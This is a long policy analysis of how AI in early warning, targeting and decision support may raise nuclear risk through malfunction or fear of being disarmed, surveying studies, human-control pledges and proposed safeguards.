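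China is building the means to launch on warning, which Chinese writers call an "early warning counterstrike". The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles so it can fire back before they explode. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) traces the emphasis on speed to official texts. A 2015 white paper called for better early warning and rapid response so China's forces would survive. A 2020 military textbook treated keeping land-based missiles on high alert as a requirement and hardly mentioned false alarms.

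This posture gives China more reason to use AI. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* makes this point about processing early-warning data, because a state that plans to launch before an attack lands has only minutes to interpret the data. Chinese researchers, including some at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, have worked on software that combines readings from many sensors into one assessment.

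Combining sensor readings can reduce errors from any one sensor, but it can also weaken dual confirmation. Suppose an infrared signal multiplies the odds of an attack by 10,000, while the radar detects nothing, which divides them by 20. Software combining the two would still report odds 500 times higher than before. A dual confirmation rule would stop the warning because the radar detected nothing.

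Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a dual-confirmation rule, though they admit outsiders cannot be very sure. Their evidence comes largely from technical journals, where researchers would naturally propose technical fixes for false alarms, so China could have strict procedures that never appear there. They also report, more worryingly, that a Chinese military research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

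There is also evidence that China is cautious about automated retaliation. A 2021 article in its armed forces' newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against it, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to adopt it. However, Saalman notes that China endorsed human control over nuclear use in 2024 but returned to a vaguer promise of human control over "relevant weapons systems" in a November 2025 white paper.

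### Missed attacks and sensitive alarms

A state that expects a disarming strike may worry more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false alarm. *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018) reviewed 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI and autonomy. According to Richter and Tom, the review found that Chinese authors, unlike American military analysts, were mainly concerned with not missing an attack.

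Schelling pointed out that, with the same equipment, missing fewer attacks means accepting more false alarms. The table uses invented numbers to show how sharply false alarms could rise. It assumes that the strength of signals from attacks follows one bell curve and the strength of signals from harmless events follows another of equal width. It also assumes that the chance of an attack is 1 percent before the alarm is taken into account.

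| Share of real attacks missed | Chance of a false alarm in a crisis | Odds that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 9.6 to 1 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.2 to 1 |

Cutting the share of attacks that go undetected from 5 percent to 0.1 percent makes false alarms 50 times as common. A leader who understands the change will give each alarm less weight, which removes much of the danger, but this protection is lost if nobody tells the leader.

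Saalman's finding does not show that China has made its alarms more sensitive. In a later interview (Gady 2018, *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy*), Saalman used "false negative" broadly, to mean failing to anticipate an attack and respond quickly enough. Better sensors or harder silos could also address that problem. Saalman added that Chinese planners recognize the danger of false alarms too, especially from false information fed into their systems, and that this is one reason for their interest in quantum encryption.

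### Threats that a machine would carry out

States may also automate because a threat can be more convincing if no person has to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version, Vladimir Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning system detects a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

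The researchers ran the experiment three times in Britain. In the first two studies, members of the public each read one version. For the second study, the researchers removed a sentence saying a computer would make the final decision, because that sentence might have exaggerated the effect. In the third, members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

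| Sample | Expected chance that Russia carries out its threat | Support for defying the threat | Expected chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | About 39 percent for both | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

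In the first study, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. Even so, 42 to 47 percent supported defying Russia. Automation did not make respondents significantly more hostile to Russia or more willing to raise military spending, so the automated threat seemed to have fewer drawbacks for Russia than the researchers had expected.

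The MPs' answers are puzzling because the MPs were more willing to back down even though they didn't think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could reason with the machine. Or the MPs may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had given in. Since the MPs saw both versions, some may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, though this should have affected their other answers too.

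Removing human choice can make a nuclear threat more credible, but it can also raise the risk of an accident. A leader might decide at the last moment that carrying out the threat would be suicidal. An automatic system would carry it out unless its designers had programmed it to stop, so the threat is easier to believe. But a person might also notice at the last moment that the warning is false. In the experiment's scenario, a radar that mistook an airliner for a strike aircraft could start a nuclear war. The system would also have to screen out the routine false alarms that human operators dismiss.

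The fear of an accident may even make the threat more effective by giving the other side another reason to back down. Automation could therefore appeal to a leader who fully understands the risk.

The researchers told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, but a real government would find it hard to convince an enemy that such a system existed. It would have good reason to bluff, since a successful bluff would bring the same advantage without the danger of an accident, and it would be unlikely to let rivals inspect its code. The experiments also tested a threat made to support an invasion, so they do not show how a state would behave if it feared being disarmed. But they suggest that a state that automated out of fear might later find the system useful for coercion.

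### How errors can increase the fear

A malfunction can also make a disarming strike seem possible when it is not. Suppose an attacker correctly believes its rival has 100 mobile launchers, and its tracking software identifies exactly 100. The attacker expects to destroy 99 percent of its targets, leaving about one launcher. But if 25 of the targets are decoys, the software has missed 25 real launchers, and about 26 will survive. Because the totals match, the attacker would be less likely to notice the error.

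An AI malfunction could make leaders wrongly believe that they can attack safely. Horowitz warns that overconfidence in AI surveillance could lead armed forces to take more risks in a crisis. The mistaken belief could also last longer than a false alarm about an incoming attack, because the attacker might not discover the mistake until after the strike.

The defender may be unable or unwilling to correct an attacker who wrongly believes it has found every launcher. Revealing which launchers are decoys would expose the real ones. Keeping the whole deception secret protects the launchers but does not deter the attacker. Yarynich similarly objected to Soviet secrecy about Perimeter, because the system could deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it. A defender would do better to let its rival know that it uses many decoys without revealing where they are.

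Errors in the defender's systems can also embolden an attacker. Geist and Lohn describe an attacker who believes it has found a pattern of launches that the other side's warning software will classify as harmless. The attacker might then expect its missiles to arrive before anyone responds. If it attacks and is wrong about the software, it will have started a nuclear war because of that mistake.

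A warning failure can make a state feel more exposed even when no attacker is involved. The effect should be strongest in a state that relies on launch on warning, because early warning protects its missiles. If its satellites miss a large test launch, or its software crashes during an exercise, its leaders learn that they might lose their silo missiles before they could fire them. They might respond by making the alarm more sensitive or predelegating launch authority, which would make the next error more dangerous. A state that relied on well-hidden submarines could simply repair the warning system.

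During a war, leaders might also mistake a malfunction for the start of a disarming attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) warned that American strikes on radars or communications that serve both conventional and nuclear forces could deepen Chinese or Russian fears for their nuclear weapons, even if the United States only wanted to win the conventional war. A software failure that disabled such a radar could have a similar effect. Machine learning makes this confusion more likely because, as SIPRI notes, it can help an attacker find unknown weaknesses in software, including in the networks that control nuclear weapons. Engineers might need hours to tell whether a fault or an enemy had disabled the radar, but leaders who relied on launch on warning would have only minutes to decide.

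## Which risk analysts consider more serious, and why they differ

Few analysts have ranked AI malfunction against the fear of being disarmed, perhaps because each can worsen the other. Most publications list both risks and the conditions that would increase them. Others stress one without arguing that it is more serious. Emphasis is weaker evidence than a ranking of which risk an analyst considers more serious, since anyone writing about early warning will write mostly about false alarms.

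### The RAND workshops

RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017, and Geist and Lohn published the results the next year. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica to imagine confrontations in which states might want to use AI. In one scenario, Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw. In another, a collapsing North Korean government attacked South Korea, Japan and China. Of the 19 people at the San Francisco workshop, seven said they worked in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. The 15 who met in Arlington, Virginia, included representatives of the US Army and the State Department, and discussed what governments could do.

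Participants agreed that advanced AI could seriously damage nuclear stability by 2040, but they disagreed about how, even within the same profession. Geist and Lohn sorted the views they heard into three camps.

| Camp | On the fear of being disarmed | On malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Complacents | AI will not be able to tell launchers from decoys, even by 2040 | Nuclear decisions are too complex for AI to contribute much |
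| Alarmists | Tracking software only has to look effective to provoke a first strike or an arms build-up | Nobody should trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision |
| Subversionists | A state that can fool the software may feel safe again | An enemy can fool warning and advisory software too |

Alarmists worry about both dangers and Complacents about neither, so the camps do not divide over which danger is worse. The camps also do not show how common each view is. Geist and Lohn suspected that Complacents were underrepresented, because the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues.

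The paper's best-known conclusion is that rivals' beliefs about AI matter to nuclear strategy at least as much as its real abilities. This compares perceived capability with real capability and doesn't establish that fear is the greater danger, since mistaken beliefs about AI can contribute to either fear or malfunction. Geist and Lohn worried about a rival overrating tracking software, but they thought software that advises on escalation would do more harm if its owner overrated it. The participants also agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something new possible, whether tracking or advice.

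SIPRI also gathered experts at workshops in Europe, Asia and the United States for its 2020 study. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) summarizes a roundtable from February 2025, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes another from a year later. Such meetings are useful for collecting arguments, but they cannot show what share of specialists holds each view, because the organizers choose whom to invite.

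### Reports that list the dangers

*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington research group CNAS, examines rivalry among the United States, China and Russia and sorts the risks into three categories: nuclear command and control, the balance between nuclear forces, and conventional weapons that use AI and could affect nuclear forces. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same categories and does not rank them.

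According to CNAS, the risk in a particular case depends on the role of humans, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours offence or defence. The first two factors matter mainly for malfunction and the third mainly for vulnerability, so two governments could apply the same test and reach different answers.

SIPRI's 2020 study also made the answer depend on circumstances, listing the size and sophistication of arsenals, the speed at which states adopt technology, geography, technological asymmetry and the maturity of the rivals' relationship. A presentation published by FUNAG (2020), a Brazilian foreign-policy foundation, said that autonomy in weapons is not enough by itself to trigger escalation.

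A later SIPRI paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), is more useful for a comparison because it covered both decision-support software and conventional weapons that could use AI to attack nuclear forces. It identified which kinds of state each would endanger most, but not which was worse. It also gave an example that belongs to neither danger alone. A state might use AI in a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, intending only to win a conventional war. The victim might respond as if the attacker were trying to disable its nuclear deterrent, even though nothing had malfunctioned and the attacker had not tried to find any missiles.

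### The case for putting fear first

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will soon let one major power disarm another. But they told the 80,000 Hours podcast that fear of being disarmed might still lead a state to protect its ability to retaliate in ways that make accidents more likely. It might drive its mobile launchers faster, which raises the risk of road accidents involving nuclear missiles. It might also send fewer radio messages to avoid interception, or let lower-ranking officers launch.

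This argument is hard to dismiss because it holds even if AI never finds a submarine. Its weakness is that states that fear being disarmed also have safer options, such as decoys, so the size of the danger depends on which options they choose.

Winter-Levy also argued that even imperfect tracking might frighten a rival. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90 percent of Russian or Chinese weapons would be useless, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. But US government policy has long been based on damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If American leaders believe this, Russia and China have reason to worry about AI that could find most but not all of their weapons.

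Bracken (2026), an emeritus professor at Yale, is much more confident in what the technology can do. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken expects international security to become more dangerous over the next 15 years, whatever policies governments adopt. One reason is that AI, combined with drones, space sensors and hacked phones, can track targets that survive by moving.

He compares this to an app that car insurers give customers a discount for using. The insurer learns how a customer normally drives, and can tell when a teenager is driving instead or how the driving changes after an hour in a pub. An armed force could similarly learn a missile unit's habits and notice when they changed.

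The comparison with the insurer's app, which reports a car's position, fits mobile launchers fairly well, since they use roads and their crews may carry phones. It fits submarines badly because their crews try to give off no signal at all while on patrol. Bracken lists submarines alongside aircraft and missiles as mobile targets, but the acoustic evidence suggests that submarines will be much harder to track.

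### The case for putting distorted information first

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association worries about AI's effect on leaders' judgment. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of options that leave out more creative solutions. Such a menu could mislead a leader even if every fact in it were correct and no sensor had failed, for example by listing four military options and no diplomatic one.

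Kimball also includes attacks on nuclear infrastructure among the dangers of AI, and says that India launched one in 2025. Su and colleagues report that India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and that one strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. The location does not mean that India was trying to disable those centres, but it gave Pakistan reason to fear for its nuclear forces. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead, which left almost no time to catch a mistake.

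Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argues that trusting unverified AI assessments has already proved dangerous in conventional war. Her example is the strike on an elementary school in Minab during the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US military used AI in that war to analyze intelligence and identify possible targets. The case shows that people can approve a strike without catching a fatal mistake. It does not show how much the software contributed to the error, since armed forces have also hit the wrong buildings without AI.

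Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, published by Chatham House, explains that AI is poorly suited to nuclear crises because they are rare and each depends on the history and habits of the states involved. A system trained on other data could miss or misread the signals. It is also hard to find out why a neural network reached its answer. In 1983, Petrov doubted a computer warning because it reported only five missiles, and he thought a real American attack would involve more. Officers with a few minutes to check an AI warning might not have such a clear basis for judging it.

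Some historical evidence supports the view that malfunction is the more serious risk. False alarms have reached national leaders, while no state is known to have fired nuclear weapons because it feared being disarmed. But no false alarm has caused a nuclear launch either. Warning errors have been more common than nuclear first strikes, but that doesn't show they are more likely than fear of being disarmed to lead to a launch.

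### Reasons to worry less

Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's paper, later wrote *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani cited his argument that AI could improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance. Winter-Levy added that Geist thinks some of the computational problems in a disarming strike may be too hard even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far himself. Both arguments are reasons to think analysts have overstated the threat to hidden forces.

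However, deception could increase the risk of malfunction. If a state protects its launchers by feeding false patterns to its rival's software for years, that software may later mistake a routine movement for preparations to attack.

An article in Lawfare warns against assuming that a future AI could do anything. It argues that states would harden their arsenals if very advanced AI seemed about to neutralize them. The argument assumes that states would notice the threat in time to respond.

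AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) comes closest to an explicit ranking. It argues that researchers have fixated on machines launching nuclear weapons and neglected three more realistic dangers: arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave people less time to think. This places both malfunction and the fear of being disarmed above autonomous launch, but doesn't rank them against each other. Arms racing resembles the fear of being disarmed, while the section on miscalculation covers AI errors and people's poor understanding of AI.

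The commentary's best point is that a gap in AI could frighten leaders even if it were much smaller than the gap between nuclear arsenals. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads, 16 percent of the American total of 3,700, but leaders seem to regard AI as a winner-take-all contest. The commentary also cites the "missile gap" of the 1950s, an imaginary Soviet lead that, by its account, contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. A false belief about a rival's technology can therefore help cause a crisis, even if it does not lead to a first strike.

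For RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay had language models work through crises hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The first use of nuclear weapons tended to come when one side was about to lose a regional conventional war, not when its survival was at stake. If real leaders behave this way, the most likely path to nuclear use may involve neither faulty AI nor a fear of being disarmed. Keay says exercises with human players had similar results, but he had given the models lessons from war games, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

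AI might even reduce both dangers. Geist and Lohn suggest that better intelligence would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, so both sides could relax. They add that this would require all sides to have equally good systems, truly peaceful intentions and good reason to trust their systems' output. If only one side had better intelligence, the other would probably feel more exposed.

| Analyst | Ranking or emphasis | Main reason |
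|---|---|---|
| Geist and Lohn, 2018 | Perceptions matter at least as much as real capability | States act on what they believe AI can do |
| SIPRI, 2020 | Depends on the states involved | Arsenals, geography and relationships differ |
| CNAS, 2025 | Depends on three factors | The same technology can be safe or dangerous |
| SIPRI, 2025 | Both, unranked | Alert forces and small forces face different dangers |
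| Messmer, 2025 | Stresses malfunction | People may lack the time or information to challenge AI |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | Stress fear | Efforts to protect forces cause accidents |
| Bracken, 2026 | Stresses vulnerability | AI can track moving targets |
| Arms Control Today, 2026 | Stresses distorted judgment | AI narrows leaders' time and choices |
| Agahi, 2026 | Stresses malfunction | People already act on flawed assessments |
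| AI Frontiers, 2026 | Autonomous launch is the least realistic danger | Leaders will not give up the decision |
| RUSI | Both hype and fear miss AI's main effect | AI can help people study escalation |

### How far ahead, and for which country?

Agahi stresses errors and Bracken stresses vulnerability partly because they look at different periods. Agahi draws on a war fought this year and on software that armed forces are already developing. Bracken looks 15 years ahead, when tracking could be much better.

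But the time horizon explains only analysts' views of the technology, because states can fear being disarmed before a working tracker exists. SIPRI's *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence Contribute to Nuclear Risk*, a summary of the 2020 study, warns that the military pursuit of AI could harm relations between nuclear states before any of them has developed a nuclear use for it. Analysts who accept this can consider fear a short-term risk too.

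Which risk is more serious depends largely on the country. By SIPRI's reasoning in 2025, misleading software is especially dangerous where a state can launch within minutes of a warning, as the United States and Russia can. States that store warheads apart from their missiles have more time to discover a mistake. AI-aided attacks on nuclear forces threaten small arsenals, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, more than large and varied ones. On these criteria, the United States should worry more about malfunction and North Korea more about being disarmed.

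Russia and China are harder to classify. Russia's large and varied force should survive a first strike, but its officers worry about being disarmed and its missiles can launch on warning, so it is exposed to both dangers. China stores its warheads separately from its missiles, which gives it time to decide, but launch on warning would reduce that time and make malfunction a more serious danger.

An author's nationality doesn't reliably predict which danger they stress. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argues that AI and new sensors threaten US missile submarines. It recommends that the United States build mobile land-based missiles. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, wrote in April 2025 about how AI in nuclear command systems could increase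 the risk of escalation.

### Would leaders believe the machine?

Analysts also differ on how much leaders would trust AI. Kimball expects leaders under stress to trust a machine over their own judgment. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani imagined someone telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubted that he would accept this without question, or be sure enough to order a strike.

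Both could be right. A president will be very suspicious of a claim that would mean risking the country on an untested attack, but much less suspicious of a routine summary of Chinese troop movements, especially if earlier summaries were accurate. AI might therefore have more influence through claims that seem too ordinary to question. This supports Kimball's concern more than the fear that a president would order a disarming strike because AI predicted it would work. It does not weaken the argument about perceived vulnerability, because Chinese leaders cannot be sure that an American president would be so skeptical.

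How serious malfunction looks also depends on how it is defined. AI Frontiers suggests that overconfident people may pose a greater danger of miscalculation than faulty machines, and Kimball treats misplaced trust as one of the main dangers of using AI. This comparison counts misplaced trust as malfunction, so the two largely agree. Under a narrower definition that covers only wrong outputs, much of what Kimball fears would not count, and malfunction would look less serious even though the actual risks were the same.

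### The trigger or the cause?

Suppose a frightened state puts its missiles on high alert and then launches them because of a false alarm. Messmer's argument focuses on the false alarm, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani's on the fear that made the state so quick to act on it. They could attribute the war to different causes even if they agreed on every event that led to it.

The earlier model of a leader facing an alarm shows why there may be no single answer. The numbers are again invented. The leader thinks there is a 1 percent chance of an attack before the alarm, and a mistaken war would be as bad as losing the whole force. A software fault causes a false alarm in 1 percent of crises. The table shows the chance of a mistaken launch in each crisis.

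| How often the leader thinks false alarms occur | Waiting would lose a tenth of the force | Waiting would lose half the force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 crises (the truth) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 crises | 0 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 crises | 1% | 1% |

In the middle row, the leader launches only if they both overrate the software and expect to lose half the force. Removing either condition would prevent every mistaken launch, so all of those launches could be blamed on either one. This is the kind of accident that Winter-Levy and Lalwani have in mind. If the leader thinks false alarms happen in only one crisis in 10,000, fear of being disarmed makes no difference, because the leader trusts the warning so much that even a small expected loss justifies launching. That is closer to what Kimball and Messmer worry about.

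In the table, correcting the leader's view of the software prevents the mistaken launch in every case where one could occur, while protecting the forces prevents it in only one. This result depends on how much protection the forces get, because a leader who would lose nothing by waiting has no reason to launch. It therefore does not by itself show that analysts who put malfunction first are right.

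### How fast will AI improve?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani say the critical question is whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, hidden forces could at times really be exposed. They point out that a rival might not notice a sudden improvement in software that analyzes existing intelligence, but would notice thousands of new sensors in the ocean.

A state cannot react to a capability it does not know about, so the immediate risk from an undetected breakthrough would be that its owner is tempted to use it. Fear of being disarmed might come later, once governments understood that they could no longer tell whether a rival had made such a breakthrough.

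Perry World House expects slower change. It argues that how fast armed forces can absorb AI matters more for reducing nuclear risk than how fast AI advances, because new technology has to fit into training, doctrine and routine. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept much of this, and expect testing and bureaucracy to slow a state down even after a sudden breakthrough. Slow absorption should give rivals more time to protect their forces, but it offers less protection against malfunction, because staff can start using a language model to draft assessments long before their organization has worked out how to check them.

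At the other extreme is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match the most capable people at every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that governments may start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI if they believe it would let its owner dominate the world. Even a state whose submarines were perfectly safe could fear losing its independence to a rival's future power, which would give it a reason to attack before that power existed.

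The speed of AI progress, however, has more effect on how worried analysts are than on which they fear more, malfunction or a disarming strike. Kimball expects self-improving AI soon and concludes that it will make letting AI into nuclear operations more dangerous. Some of RAND's participants in 2017 thought AI might reach a plateau, which would have limited both dangers, but so far it has not.

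## Choosing safeguards that reduce one risk without raising the other

Governments' commitments on AI and nuclear weapons are mostly promises that a person will make the final decision. This guards against part of the malfunction risk but doesn't address the fear of being disarmed, because a state could keep people in charge of every launch and still use AI to track every missile submarine its rival sends to sea. Other safeguards could ease that fear, but some would make a state rely more on its warning software or give it less time to catch an error.

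### What states have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Other nuclear states have made similar promises, with important differences in wording. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these promises.

| Source | Wording | Stage it covers |
|---|---|---|
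| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Information, decision and execution |
| United States and China, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| US law, fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
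| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decision |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decision |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

Only the 2022 wording clearly covers the warning and intelligence that leaders rely on, which is where an AI error would probably enter. The Trump administration repeated its substance in May 2026. But nobody has agreed what counts as "critical to informing" a decision. An AI-written summary of Chinese troop movements might seem routine at first and prove critical days later. The US law is much narrower. A president misled by faulty software could order a launch, and officers could carry it out by hand, without violating the policy.

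Russia opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them clearly. The complaint is fair, but opposing the terms also lets Russia avoid accepting a definition.

The promises have not grown steadily stronger. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, notes that the State Department's 2023 draft declaration on military AI included the 2022 commitment, but the current version does not. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By this account, the understanding also covers conventional attacks, which could threaten nuclear forces,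 but it would still allow AI to find the targets if a person ordered the attack.

The United Nations General Assembly tried to go further in December 2025. Its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, and urged nuclear states to publish policies putting that control into practice. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. No nuclear-armed state voted in favor. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a graduate school in Singapore.

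Seven of those nine states had already endorsed human control in some form. They may have objected to the resolution's wider scope, or to its opening statement that only eliminating nuclear weapons can guarantee against their use. The resolution on nuclear command met much wider opposition than a broader resolution on military AI, which had passed at the committee stage by 166 to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

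### Finding out whether a person is in control

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in *Arms Control Today* that November, argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from a research institute at the US National Defense University, offers a definition that would help. It describes meaningful involvement as a lasting ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override" what a system produces. An armed force could turn each of these verbs into a test:

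- **Understand.** Can the officer name the sensors behind a warning, or only repeat the software's score?
- **Allow.** What happens if nobody responds? If the process continues, nobody's permission was needed.
- **Challenge.** Do crews notice when an exercise includes a wrong output?
- **Override.** Can the officer stop the process in the time available, and does it stay stopped?

Even if crews caught all 60 errors planted in an exercise, their true miss rate could still be as high as 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Crews are also more alert when they know they are in an exercise than on an ordinary night. Planting a false attack in the live system would be more realistic, but it would repeat the 1979 accident, when test data reached NORAD's screens.

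Fail-safe reviews cover the whole system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as regular, independent and thorough checks of whether a state has done all it can to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. It wants every nuclear state to conduct new reviews that account for AI, because older ones may have relied on the assumption that systems behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

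A government can carry out such a review without a rival's consent and keep the results secret. Getting anyone to act on the findings is the hard part, as GAO found when it warned the Air Force about NORAD's computers. The best sign that a review works would be a delayed or cancelled system, or evidence in a later review that the faults had been repaired.

A review also has to cover systems outside nuclear command. Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, still thinks AI's indirect influence on commanders may be a bigger danger than AI with launch authority. Much of the software with that influence belongs to conventional forces and intelligence agencies, and a team reviewing nuclear weapons might have no right to inspect it.

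### A ceiling of one in ten million

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose judging a command system by how rarely it fails, whether or not people are in the loop. They take the idea from nuclear power. American regulators first prescribed a reactor's safety features and later added targets for results. By 1986, they had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. In the regulators' example of this approach, a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet lets its maker choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

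For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest that states might keep the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts with an error and follows it through each safeguard that could stop it. Suppose software invents a threat ten times a year, and a backup system, the operators and the leader each miss one error in 100. If those failures are independent, the yearly chance of a launch is

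10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

That is 100 times the ceiling. If one invented threat in 1,000 is convincing enough to fool both the backup and the operators, the added risk is 10 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, ten times the original risk. All the inputs are hypothetical, but the calculation shows why shared software is dangerous.

A state could not confirm from experience that it had met the ceiling, because it would need about 30 million years without an accident to be 95 percent confident. Existing estimates of the risk are also far above the ceiling. The low end of Barrett and colleagues' main range for inadvertent US-Russian war, 0.02 percent a year, is 2,000 times the ceiling. Either today's systems are far from meeting the ceiling or the estimates are much too high, and the available evidence is not enough to tell which.

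Verification between rivals would be harder still. An accurate event tree lists ways to defeat a state's nuclear command, so no state would share one. Saltini and Pan concede that human and organizational failures are hard to quantify and that countries may find the exercise infeasible. They think it would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a pledge of human control guarantees.

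The method seems more useful for comparing two designs within a single government. Engineers may not know whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, but they can often tell that running two sensors through the same program increases it. The ceiling also doesn't cover the risk of failing to retaliate after a real attack. A state could meet the ceiling by making launches so difficult that retaliation might fail, which would increase its fear of being disarmed.

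### Making a disarming strike harder

A state can reduce its own fear of being disarmed with tunnels, decoys and quieter submarines, without anyone's permission. Its rival can help by keeping certain weapons at a distance. For example, if a cruise missile flies at 900 kilometers an hour towards a launcher that can move at 30 kilometers an hour in any direction, firing the missile from farther away gives the launcher more time to move.

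| Distance of the missile from the launcher | Flight time | Area the launcher could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 20 minutes | 314 sq km |
| 1,200 km | 80 minutes | 5,027 sq km |

Moving the missile four times as far away makes the area where the launcher could be 16 times as large. A limit on how close missiles can be deployed therefore helps even if the attacker's image-recognition software is perfect, unless the attacker can keep tracking the launcher and redirect the missile in flight. The limit would also reduce malfunction risk, because a longer flight gives the defender more time to check a warning.

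The treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which ended in 2019, had a similar effect on land-based weapons in Europe. The two sides destroyed their missiles while inspectors watched. A new, narrower limit could keep such missiles out of particular regions, where satellites could look for their launch vehicles. But ships, submarines and aircraft can carry similar weapons, and the trucks that Ukraine sent into Russia in 2025 would probably have escaped notice. The United States may also want missiles near China to defend Taiwan or Japan, so a limit that reassured China could worry American allies.

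Countries could limit submarine tracking by agreeing to keep foreign attack submarines out of certain areas. In Stefanick's example, two hunters have about a 29 percent chance of finding a lone missile submarine within three weeks. If they had to stay out until a crisis began and then took a week to arrive, the chance would fall to about 21 percent. The gain is modest, and a defender could not be sure that nobody was cheating, since good attack submarines are hard to detect. Satellites offer an indirect check because they can show which submarines are in port. If eight of a navy's ten attack submarines are there, no more than two can be hunting.

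Talks about doctrine require less of each side and could correct specific mistakes. For example, American officials could explain that the 15 to 30 minutes in the Chinese article on faster decisions appears to describe the time for responding to an attack, not for planning one. They would find it harder to reassure Russia about Dark Eagle, because they would have to reveal how deeply it can penetrate concrete, and Russian planners might not believe them. Kimball also wants nuclear states to agree that the sole purpose of their nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A frightened government may discount such a promise, since a rival could break it as soon as a war began.

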